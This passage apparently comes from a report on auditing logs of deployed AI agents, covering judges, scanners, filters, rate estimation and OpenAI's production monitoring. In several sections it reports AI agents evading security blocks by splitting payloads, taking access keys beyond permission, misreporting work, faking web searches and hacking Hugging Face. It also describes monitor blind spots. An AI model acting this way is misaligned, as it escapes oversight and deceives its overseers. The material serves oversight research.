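Another pattern can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the agent must make no payment between asking for approval (q) and receiving an answer (s). In the published pattern for "between", the formula is

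□((q ∧ ¬s ∧ ◇s) → (¬p U s))

Because of ◇s, the rule applies only if an answer eventually arrives. If an agent asked for approval, paid $740 immediately and never received an answer, the monitor would report no violation.

The timing of a violation can also be ambiguous. One TextWorld rule allows the agent to take the knife only if it cuts something within the next four steps. A violation could be assigned to the step when the agent took the knife or the step when the time ran out, so the researchers had to specify the later one in the rule. Otherwise, if a judge and a monitor assigned the violation to different steps, an auditor comparing them event by event would count it as two errors.

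A retailer can catch many of these mistakes by testing the formula on short invented runs that a manager has marked as acceptable or not. A program can search for the most useful runs, which are those where two possible translations give different results. For the two versions of constraint A, the shortest such run is an approval followed by two large refunds. A manager who has never seen a formula can decide whether the second refund needed its own approval.

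Elkoussy and Perez avoid translating rules from English by writing them directly in terms of recorded tool calls. This shows which log entry each part of a rule refers to, but people who know the business have to write the rules. Elkoussy and Perez did not study what mistakes these people make.

### A mechanical rule and a judge on the same answers

Some rules about meaning can be approximated by a mechanical check that takes little compute. AgentLTL, for example, tests whether an answer is grounded (supported by the tool results) by requiring every name, file path and number in it to appear in some tool result. Elkoussy and Perez compared this rule with a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which read the question, all the tool calls and the answer, then decided whether the tool results supported every factual claim. They combined the judge's decisions from five readings of each run.

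The two methods agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs. This is much less impressive than it sounds. The rule accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%, so two methods that accepted answers at random at those rates would agree about 75.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.09.

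The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of runs:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts | 47 | 354 |
| Rule rejects | 76 | 1,440 |

The rule rejected about 6 in 10 of the answers the judge accepted, so the table doesn't support Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient for a grounded answer. If the judge had accepted only answers that passed the rule, the judge and the rule would have agreed on about 85% of runs.

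Nobody compared either method with human labels, so the experiment can't show which one was right more often. The rule accepts refusals, and it may also reject a correct answer if its file path is written slightly differently from the tool's. The judge may overlook a tool result in a long run or disagree with people about what counts as support. A person could find out which problem was more common by reading 50 runs from each of the two groups of disagreements.

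A retailer could write a similar rule for constraint D, such as "every number of days in a reply must appear in the returns policy". This would catch an invented 90-day return period, but it would miss "we'll make an exception for you" and accept a 60-day period that applies only to a different product. The rule is useful as an additional check, though the retailer would still need a reader to find the violations it misses.

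### Validating a reader against people

Dubois and colleagues use the word "scanner" for any automated method of finding patterns in logs, from a keyword search to an LLM judge. To validate a scanner, they recommend running it, having people label a varied sample of its results, and comparing those labels with the scanner's output. The sample should include records the scanner did not flag, since flagged records alone can't show what it missed.

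If violations are rare, the validation set may contain too few to measure the true-positive rate. The auditor can then run a broader scanner over more of the log and have people check what it finds. For constraint D, a broad scanner might look for any promise, and a person could decide which promises the policy forbids. The auditor can also add artificial examples, though these may be easier to detect than real violations.

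One careful person can label objective facts, such as whether a tool call succeeded. For questions of judgement, several people should label the same records, ideally without knowing the scanner's verdicts. The people and the scanner should use the same definitions, so Dubois and colleagues advise putting any change to a definition in the shared rubric, not only in the scanner's prompt.

The researchers illustrate the process with Inspect Scout, an open-source program for scanning logs. They wanted to know whether AI agents had done badly on a cybersecurity test because the agents refused to attempt parts of it. A keyword scanner for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals, but reading the logs showed that agents also phrased refusals in other ways. The researchers then wrote an LLM scanner with four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

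On 400 labelled samples, the scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right category 99.0% of the time. These are excellent results, but there are reasons for caution. A single researcher supplied the labels. The text names GPT-5 as the validated scanner but gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4. After reviewing the results, the team widened one category to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, then tested the new scanner on the same validation set. A new set would give a fairer test, because the changes may fit the old one too closely. Refusals are probably also easier to recognize than promises that break a detailed returns policy.

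Dubois and colleagues do not say how large a validation set should be. By the rule of three, people would have to label at least 30,000 compliant runs, and find no false flags, to show that the false-positive rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The retailer needs a rate that low for 90% of its flags to be correct. Estimating the share of correct flags directly, by reading a few hundred flagged runs, takes much less work.

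To reduce errors before validation, the researchers recommend having a scanner explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict and cite the lines it relied on, since scanners sometimes report text that isn't in the log. They also recommend splitting long runs into pieces and telling the scanner clearly that its job is to grade the run, because some scanners start doing the agent's task themselves. LLM graders can favour longer answers and the output of models similar to themselves, so a retailer should consider using a reader from a different developer than its agent's. The retailer has to validate the reader again whenever it changes the reader's model.

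### How context changes an automated audit

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the results of an automated audit depend on the material the auditor model receives. It uses Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a situation, a target model acts in it, and judges score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. Petri's auditors don't read the logs of a deployed system.

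The study covered three kinds of bad behaviour in coding tasks, with 20 audits for most combinations of auditor, target and material. The effects were clearest for reward hacking, in which an agent uses an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. When auditors received an existing codebase as inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. When they received records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, scores rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

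The auditors seem to have learned little from the records. Slater and colleagues repeated the test with only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark, and most of the increase remained. The records had no such effect with another description of reward hacking. Neither kind of material consistently affected the other two behaviours, which were following harmful instructions and giving in to a user who wanted a bad code change.

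This is only indirect evidence about log readers. The extra material changed the situations that the auditors invented, so the targets may really have behaved differently. A log reader can't change the log, but if its prompt describes typical violations, it may look for those and overlook others. The retailer should therefore test different versions of the prompt on the same labelled runs. If it changes the prompt in December, it should also reread some of November's runs with the new prompt before concluding that the agent's behaviour has changed.

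When the researchers scored one set of audits with a yes-or-no question instead of the 10-point scale, effects that had been clear for most pairs were no longer significant. Three judge models agreed moderately on behaviour, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63 to 0.75 (as with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

Slater and colleagues first chose Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge but replaced it with this panel because Sonnet 5 refused too often. A retailer's reader might also refuse, for example when a customer's message contains threats. The retailer should count those runs as unread and give them to another reader, because a program that treats a missing verdict as "no violation" would pass them without a check.

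### Estimating the violation rate

Suppose the retailer's reader checks all 10 million runs for constraint D and flags 2% of them. The share of flagged runs is not the violation rate, because some flags are wrong and the reader misses some violations. With b for the true violation rate,

share flagged = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

Solving for b gives

b = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. If the reader has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%, the estimate is 0.005 / 0.785 = 0.64%, or about 64,000 runs. The estimate rises to 1.3% if the false-positive rate is 1%, and falls to zero if it is 2%, because false positives alone would then explain all the flags.

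The result is much less sensitive to the true-positive rate. Lowering that rate from 80% to 70% raises the estimate only from 0.64% to 0.73%. The retailer therefore has to measure the false-positive rate precisely. If people label 1,000 compliant runs and the reader flags 15 of them, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.8% to 2.5%. That interval is wide enough that there may have been no violations.

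Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids estimating the two error rates separately. People label a random sample of the log, and the auditor uses the sample to measure how far the reader's total is off:

estimate = share flagged in the whole log + (share of violations in the sample − share flagged in the sample)

If people find 64 violations in a random sample of 10,000 runs and the reader flagged 200 runs in the same sample, the reader's rate is 1.36 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 2% gives 0.64%. For a large enough random sample, the method gives valid confidence intervals even if the reader is inaccurate, though they will then be wide.

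A later version by Angelopoulos, John Duchi and Tijana Zrnic gives the reader less weight if its flags are unreliable. It starts with the violation rate that people found in the sample and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the reader's flag rates on the whole log and on the sample. Suppose the reader flags 1.8% of the sample but 2% of the log, so the sample probably contains slightly too few violations. If the best weight is about a quarter, the estimate rises from the 0.64% that people found to 0.69%. The original method uses the full difference and gives 0.84%.

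An auditor can also sample flagged and unflagged runs separately, as in the stratified sample of large and small refunds. The table shows roughly how many runs people must label to estimate the rate of 0.64% to within 0.13 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The estimates assume that people label correctly and that the language model has already read the whole log.

| Method | Runs for people to label |
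|---|---|
| Measure the false-positive rate, then correct the reader's total | 54,000 compliant runs, plus some violations |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 36,000 |
| Random sample, without using the reader | 14,000 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 11,500 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged runs | 4,400 (900 flagged and 3,500 unflagged) |

Two of the methods that use the reader require more human work than not using it at all. The reader produces more than twice as many false flags as there are violations, and these methods have to estimate that large error precisely before they can subtract it. Sampling flagged and unflagged runs separately works best because people can concentrate on the flagged runs, where about one in four is a violation, and still check how many violations the reader missed.

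The auditor needs the 3,500 unflagged runs, even though they will contain only about five violations, because reading only flagged runs gives no estimate of how many violations the reader misses. Here it misses one in five, or about 13,000 in the whole log. The labelled runs should come from the same period as the rest of the log. If the retailer changes its returns policy in June, a reader that still has the old policy in its prompt may have a very different error rate afterwards.

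## Experiments on filtering records before costly review

Having a language model review every action in the retailer's log would cost an estimated $478,000. A two-stage design costs less because the model reads only the records that a cheap program has selected as suspicious. The model therefore can't catch anything the program misses.

### A filter made of rules

Zhang and colleagues tested this design with two kinds of rules. A single-event rule selects an action based on that action alone, such as a shell command that contains certain words. In a refund log, it might select replies that contain "guarantee" or a number of days. A sequence rule also uses earlier events, so it can, for example, select an outgoing message if the agent has already read sensitive data.

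When an action matches a rule, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reads the action along with the task, the most recent events and a description of the rule. It classifies the action as "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", and the system flags the run after one "malicious" or three "suspicious" verdicts. The system can block actions before they happen, but the same two stages, rule matching and model review, would also work on a stored log.

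A language model wrote most of the rules. It started with a generic prompt and a single rule that selected every action that changes something or sends information out. Over five rounds, it revised the rules and the prompt together, using examples of missed violations and false flags from 80 runs. The researchers kept a revision only if it increased

J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C / C₀

where C is the average number of tokens per run and C₀ is that number at the start. On these 80 runs, the true-positive rate rose from 47.5% to 95.0%, which added 0.475 to J. Cutting the tokens by more than half added only about 0.05.

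J weights the true-positive and false-positive rates equally, which makes sense if half the runs are violations. If only one run in 100,000 is a violation, raising the true-positive rate by one percentage point catches one more violation in the retailer's log, while raising the false-positive rate by one point adds 100,000 false alarms. The retailer should therefore give the false-positive rate far more weight when it tunes its own filter.

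### Results on 149 test runs

The data came from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks in which simulated colleagues sometimes press the agent to do something unsafe. Zhang and colleagues replayed published runs and kept the 303 on which an automatic check and a language-model judge agreed. They used 154 for development and 149, from different tasks, for the final test. Of the test runs, 81 were unsafe and 68 were safe.

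| Method | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Untuned filter | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned filter | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned filter found 59 unsafe runs, compared with 66 under full review, and used 69% fewer tokens. The untuned filter did badly even though it sent most actions on for review, so its generic prompt was probably a bigger problem than its rules. This is uncertain because no test combined the tuned rules with the generic prompt.

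Full review caught ten unsafe runs that the tuned filter did not. In five of them, the rules skipped the decisive action:

- Two actions, a software upgrade and a call from a Python program, weren't on the keyword list.
- No rule covered final reports, and one of these was harmful.
- Two were browser clicks, which the log recorded only as element numbers, without the text of the button or link.

In the other five, the model read the relevant actions but its verdicts were too mild to flag the run, so better rules would not have helped.

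Some of the detections are also doubtful. The model provider's safety system refused 15 of the 347 review requests, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. For 14 of the 59 detected runs, a refusal was the only reason for the flag. If refusals were not counted, the true-positive rate would be at least 55.6% for the tuned filter and at least 64.2% for full review. These are minimums because review of a run stopped at the first refusal.

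The false-positive rate is even less certain. The 5.9% is four of 68 safe runs, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 14%. On 74 development runs held back for validation, tuning doubled the rate from 12.1% to 24.2%, even though most of the validation tasks also appeared in the runs used for tuning. Zhang and colleagues explain that some safe validation runs repeatedly drew "suspicious" verdicts.

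They also simulated two multi-agent systems, each with ten attacks and ten harmless runs. The filter caught every attack without a false flag and saved more than 80% of the tokens. But ten harmless runs per system are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 25%.

### The same rates on 10 million runs

Suppose the retailer's log contains 100 violations, the upper limit after a clean sample of 300,000 runs. The test rates then give these results:

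| Method | Violations caught | False alarms | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every action | 82 | 1,180,000 | 478 billion |
| Tuned filter | 73 | 590,000 | 146 billion |

About one in 8,000 of the tuned filter's flags would be real. That is still 12 times better than picking runs at random, but the retailer would get about 1,600 flags a day. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take about 36 people working every day of the year.

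This calculation is only illustrative, because the test runs were office tasks, not refunds. The researchers also removed runs on which the two labels disagreed, which probably left clearer cases than a real log contains. The validation split's false-positive rate would produce 2.4 million false alarms. The token estimate may be too high, since more than half of the test runs were unsafe and a log of routine refunds should trigger fewer reviews. The researchers assume that nobody has tampered with the log.

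*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test of a security system that gives a more realistic idea of how many alerts people can handle. Simple detectors reduced 422,509 events a day, slightly fewer than the retailer's, to 4,732 signals. After combining related signals, the system sent 85 alerts a day to a language model. Analysts received 42 to 47 a day, of which two or three were false.

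At ten minutes each, one person can review 45 alerts in a full day. The retailer could therefore handle a false-positive rate of about 0.16% with one reviewer, or 0.8% with a team of five. Even at 0.16%, only about one alert in 225 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 140,000.

A second reader could reduce that number. If its errors were independent of the first reader's, the auditor could multiply their rates, and a second reader with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would leave 66 violations and 5,900 false alarms, or about 16 a day. But two readers often make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that this is typical of two differently prompted models from one family, and recommends a second stage that uses another provider's model or different evidence. For example, the retailer could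 compare each flagged promise with what the agent paid.

### Keywords and patterns

A text search takes less compute than any other filter. UK AISI's *Scanners*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software, gives the example of searching an agent's messages for "password", "secret" and "token". The search can run during a task or later on stored logs. It misses violations that don't contain any of the listed words. Dubois and colleagues' search for refusals missed some for this reason.

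*Escalate or Close* (2026) measured how many attacks such a filter can miss in web traffic. The second stage was Jev, an inexpensive model that returns probabilities instead of text. When a rule-based first stage forwarded the most suspicious 20% of traffic, the system caught at least 89% of every attack type held out of training. It caught 73% of a set of recent attacks, while Jev alone caught 98%. It caught 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave 80% of these attacks a score of zero, the same score they gave most harmless traffic.

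With the rules as its first stage, the system caught 97% of attacks of one held-out type. It caught 79% with a small language model instead and 19% with a model based on short character sequences. The retailer should therefore test its filter on kinds of forbidden promises that it didn't use to build the filter.

### Anomaly scores

An anomaly detector learns what normal runs look like and flags those that differ. *TraceAegis* (2025) extracts recurring sequences of actions from an agent's past runs, then checks new runs against them. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), TraceAegis reached an F1 score above 0.94 but needs labelled templates for each scenario. The same paper mentions another detector that was trained on 35,000 artificial runs and flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

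Normal behaviour also changes. *LumiMAS* (2025) tested its detector after a change to an agent in the application. The detector found 90% of anomalies but also flagged 27% of normal runs. A new returns policy could have a similar effect on the retailer's detector by making thousands of correct refunds look unusual.

An anomaly detector misses common violations. If the agent has wrongly offered a 60-day return period since its launch, the detector has learned to treat that offer as normal.

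### Groups of similar runs

An auditor can sort runs into groups and read a few from each instead of scoring them. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that does this for millions of agent steps. The system converts each step into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that steps with similar text get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then forms the groups, and a language model names each one after reading a small sample. The number of language-model calls depends on the number of groups rather than the size of the log. Dar reports no detection rates, so it isn't clear how many problems this method finds.

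A rare violation can be hard to find in a large group of ordinary steps. "We can accept this return after 30 days" and "we can't accept this return after 30 days" will probably be put in the same group, although only one may break the policy. Dar suggests also reading the steps farthest from a group's centre, where a mixture of activities is easiest to notice. New steps go to the nearest existing group, so new behaviour may get an old label and go unnoticed until someone rebuilds the groups.

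*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) compares groups of runs, such as those of two models on the same tasks. A language model summarizes each action, and the program looks for kinds of actions that are much more common in one group than in the others. This revealed a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, because agents could copy the original code from the project's history. After the maintainers fixed this, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

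In three tests, a reviewer who followed Hodoscope's order reached the first confirmed problem within about four actions. Random sampling took 6 to 23 times as many. In two of these tests, though, the problem behaviour made up 1% to 2% of the actions, so random sampling would also find an example fairly quickly. There is no evidence for a similar gain when one run in 100,000 is a violation, and Zhong and colleagues say that the method may miss behaviour that occurs in only a few runs. The method also loses its advantage if the behaviour is equally common in every group. The retailer could compare runs before and after an update to find promises that the new version introduced, but this would not find promises that both versions make.

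### A quick reading before a careful one

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter for the actions of its coding agent. Fixed rules let through harmless actions, such as reading files. For each remaining action, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a one-word answer on whether to block it, with instructions to block if in doubt. The same model reasons about the action in detail only if the answer is yes.

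On 10,000 real tool calls, the quick reading wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the careful reading reduced this to 0.4%. But the careful reading also raised the share of violations missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. These are the company's own figures. With only 52 actions, the true share missed after the careful reading could be from about 8% to 30%. The rates are per tool call, so a compliant refund run with five calls would have about a 2% chance of a false flag if errors are independent.

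In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but accepted something that only looked like the user's consent. The retailer could have the same problem with approvals in chat messages. This filter reads only the user's messages and the tool calls, so it cannot detect a forbidden promise in the agent's replies.

A quick first stage doesn't always reduce the review work much. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested one for finding pop-ups and similar overlays in images of 2,364 web pages. The first stage had to forward 98.9% of the pages to keep every overlay, and halving the number forwarded lost about a third of the overlays. Its scores were almost the same for all pages, so no threshold could separate pages with overlays from those without them well.

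Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can be a better first stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a system that achieved most of a language-model classifier's performance for little more than the cost of a probe. But an ordinary log contains only text, so the auditor would have to run that text through a model again to get the internal activity.

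### Looking for misses in the unflagged records

A filter's misses are all among the records it did not flag, so reviewing only flagged records can't show whether it caught 90% of the violations or 1%. The study of harmful actions reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* has this limitation. It used only sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, so it can't show how much harm occurred in the others.

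Lawyers face the same question when software searches millions of documents for evidence. They use the term "elusion" for the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points.

A sample of this size is far too small for rare violations. The tuned filter would leave about 9.4 million runs unflagged. If people read 2,399 of these and found no violations, the rest could still contain almost 12,000, in which case the 73 that the filter caught would be less than 1% of the total. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) similarly warns that samples of this size can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

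To show with 95% confidence that the filter caught at least half of the violations, people would have to read about 387,000 unflagged runs and find no violations. If the filter had missed 27 violations, the chance of finding none in that sample would be only about one in three.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) proposes reducing this work for social media posts through stratified sampling, with posts grouped by a classifier's scores. This would help the retailer only if the missed violations tend to have high scores. A classifier has very little information about some records, such as a browser click logged only as a number.

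Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a similar method at Pinterest. It selects content in proportion to

views × (risk score + ε)

where ε is a small positive number. Because of ε, even content with a risk score close to zero has a chance of selection. With the usual reweighting, a poor risk score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

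## Reports from routine auditing of live systems

Some AI companies already use language models to read the records of live systems. Most of the published results come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have mainly been able to check records that a law or a court forced a company to release.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

OpenAI's March 2026 post *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* describes how the company monitors the coding agents its employees use. OpenAI started with these agents because they can use some internal systems and read the code of their own safeguards. The table gives OpenAI's figures as reported in AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, whose author credits an AI assistant with writing support.

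| | |
|---|---|
| Reader | GPT-5.4 Thinking, at its highest reasoning setting |
| What it reads | Whole sessions, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and results |
| Period | About five months |
| Runs reviewed | Tens of millions |
| Share of traffic not covered | Less than 0.1% |
| Delay | Up to 30 minutes after the end of the interaction |
| Alerts of moderate severity | About 1,000, many from OpenAI's own deliberate tests |
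| Alerts of the highest severity | None |

The model checks whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it broke OpenAI's security or compliance rules. If the model finds a possible problem, it alerts the safety and security teams.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, that is one alert per 20,000 runs. The agents misbehave more often than that, but minor incidents don't trigger alerts at this level. OpenAI describes three kinds of misbehaviour as "common": getting around restrictions, misreporting what the agent did, and hiding doubts from the user. By "common" it means that they affect less than 1% of traffic, or fewer than 200,000 of 20 million runs.

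OpenAI's examples differ in how much interpretation they require. One agent ran into an access block, guessed that security software was responsible, and tried splitting its payload into many small steps so that none would look suspicious. A rule applied to one event at a time would probably miss this. Another agent couldn't log in to Slack, so it took access keys from the computer's password store. A simple program could catch that if the log contains the agent's commands. To catch misreporting, a labeller could extract claims such as "I ran the tests", and a program could look for the matching tool call. Hidden doubts appear only in the agent's reasoning, so an auditor can't find them unless the log includes that reasoning.

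In the first example, the developer's instructions had accidentally encouraged the workaround. OpenAI changed the instructions, which made such behaviour less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

Such a review probably costs millions of dollars. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 47,800 tokens per run on office tasks. At that rate, 20 million runs take almost a trillion tokens, or about $1 million at $1 per million tokens. Coding sessions are often longer, and a leading model at its highest setting costs more.

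A thirty-minute delay is short for an audit, but an agent that issues refunds would already have paid the money by then. OpenAI plans to have the monitor check high-risk actions before an agent carries them out.

### Coverage and missed violations

When a model reads almost every run, there is almost no sampling error, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the model's mistakes. If the model catches each serious violation with probability s, independently of the others, it is as likely to find at least one as a perfect reader of a random fraction s of the log. The table shows how many violations the log must contain for a 95% chance of at least one alert.

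| Share of violations the model catches | Violations needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

Even a poor reader can therefore provide strong evidence that violations are rare. If it catches only 10% of violations and raises no alert in 20 million runs, the auditor can exclude a rate above about 1 in 690,000. If a perfect reader finds no violations in a random sample of 300,000 runs, the auditor can only exclude rates above 1 in 100,000.

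However, a reader's misses are rarely independent. It may miss every violation of a certain kind, for example because its prompt doesn't cover them or because the agent's reasoning shows no sign of them. The probability s is then zero for that kind, and reading more runs doesn't help. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently estimate how much the monitor misses in ordinary traffic. The absence of top-level alerts is therefore good evidence against serious misbehaviour that GPT-5.4 can recognize, but weak evidence against other kinds.

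OpenAI has two other pieces of evidence. First, the monitor flagged every incident that employees reported independently. But if there were ten such reports, the monitor could still be missing up to 26% of similar incidents, at 95% confidence. Employees also tend to report incidents that are easy to notice, so the monitor may do worse on the rest. Second, the monitor performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to secretly sabotage changes to OpenAI's code, though OpenAI considers the test unrealistically easy in many ways. For a refund agent, having people read a random sample of unflagged runs would be a more direct check.

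The unmonitored 0.1%, which could be as many as 20,000 of 20 million runs, also matters more than its size suggests. Most of these runs come from custom or local setups, which someone who wanted to avoid the monitor would use.

The coverage figure also applies only to the coding agents employees use in their daily work. The OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were instead taking part in security evaluations with fewer safeguards. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

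OpenAI has since extended its reviews to other kinds of runs. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make its monitor miss fewer cases of similar behaviour, then searched millions of past training and evaluation runs. It can't prepare the monitor in this way for behaviour it hasn't seen yet.

OpenAI announced in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it would use much more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also watching more closely which tools the models use and what they do with them. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted on the blog thezvi, said the company had slowed some training to strengthen security and monitoring.

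OpenAI has its own tests of whether its models reveal enough in their reasoning for a monitor to work. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of these tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* so that other developers can run them on their own models. OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally used some models' reasoning to determine their rewards in training, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reviewed OpenAI's analysis of the consequences and mostly agreed with it (*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*). Neither the tests nor the review measures how many violations the monitor misses in live traffic.

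### Exploratory and targeted scans of ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI also scans conversations from ChatGPT, after removing information that identifies users. According to AI Productivity's *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production*, the company uses two kinds of scans. In an exploratory scan, a model looks for any kind of misbehaviour, including kinds nobody has described before. In a targeted scan, it estimates how often one known kind occurs.

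An exploratory scan found what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic, then behaved as if it had searched the web. Nobody at OpenAI had predicted this, and it accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour at release. Once an auditor knows the pattern, a check that uses much less computation may be enough. A program could pick out conversations with browser calls that contain only a calculation, and a language model would need to read only those conversations.

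Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report the most detailed results. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, GPT-5 Thinking decided whether the last reply in a conversation was an example. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4:

| Behaviour | Cases per 100,000 replies |
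|---|---|
| Making up facts | 322 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 259 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 247 |
| Lying about tools | 207 |
| Calculator hacking | 35 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 8 |

The rates depend heavily on how accurately GPT-5 Thinking labels the replies. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier reports, but Williams and colleagues warn that the graders may be imperfect. A false-positive rate of 0.03% would wrongly flag about 30 of every 100,000 replies, almost as many as the total for calculator hacking.

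The data also exclude conversations with attached files and those from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and companies that use OpenAI's models through its programming interface. These rates may therefore not apply to a retailer's refund agent, which would usually run through that interface.

### How rare a new behaviour the scan could find

Before looking at the GPT-5.4 results, the researchers publicly registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. The scan found no new kinds. The sample contained about 700,000 replies, so by the rule of three, a behaviour that never appeared in it probably occurs in fewer than about 0.4 of every 100,000.

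Their limit is higher for two reasons. They assumed that the scan would notice a new behaviour only if the sample contained at least ten examples. They also wanted 95% confidence for up to ten new behaviours at once, which leaves a 0.5% chance of error for each. A behaviour that averages 20 examples per 700,000 replies, or 2.9 per 100,000, has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in a sample of that size.

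The calculation also assumes that the scan always discovers a behaviour with ten or more examples. There is little evidence for this, because calculator hacking is the only new behaviour the researchers could test it on, and it was fairly common. If the scan recognized only half of the examples and needed to recognize ten, the limit would double to 5.7 in 100,000, and if it didn't recognize the behaviour as a problem at all, the calculation would give no limit.

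Even a large audit is likely to miss very rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million. They suggest sampling riskier conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, as in the stratified and importance samples described earlier.

An exploratory scan can also overstate violation rates. If an auditor looks at a hundred groups of customers and picks the one with the highest violation rate, that rate is probably high partly by chance. Guan and colleagues had the same problem when they used only test questions on which a model seemed to misbehave more after a change to the prompt, because some of these differences were noise. They now use 60% of the answers to each question to decide whether to include it, and the remaining 40% to measure the effect.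 The retailer could search half of its log for suspicious groups and calculate their violation rates from the other half.

### Predicting the rates before release

Williams and colleagues also tested whether OpenAI can estimate these rates before it releases a model. They took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and scanned the results. The predicted and measured rates were strongly correlated across three releases. In 13 cases, the rate of harmful content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused problems in the past, correctly predicted 7.

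The method badly underestimated calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, up from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. If the behaviour had been new, an exploratory scan of the simulated replies might well have missed it. The researchers attribute the error mostly to differences between the simulation and the live system. Overall, the method was no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

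The rates often changed more while a model was in use than from one model to the next. Users' requests change, and OpenAI adjusts its instructions to the model after release. So an auditor who sees more violations in December than in November shouldn't assume that a model update in December caused the increase.

Publicly registering their predictions helped the researchers correct a mistake. They had registered a rate of 74 cases of made-up facts per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2, but the correct rate was 267.7. The wrong number had favoured their method. Outsiders could read the registered predictions but would have needed OpenAI's private data to find the error.

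To see whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues tried it on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent data. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough idea of which problems are common, at least in ordinary chats. They didn't test this approach on agents that use many tools.

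### Users' reactions as evidence

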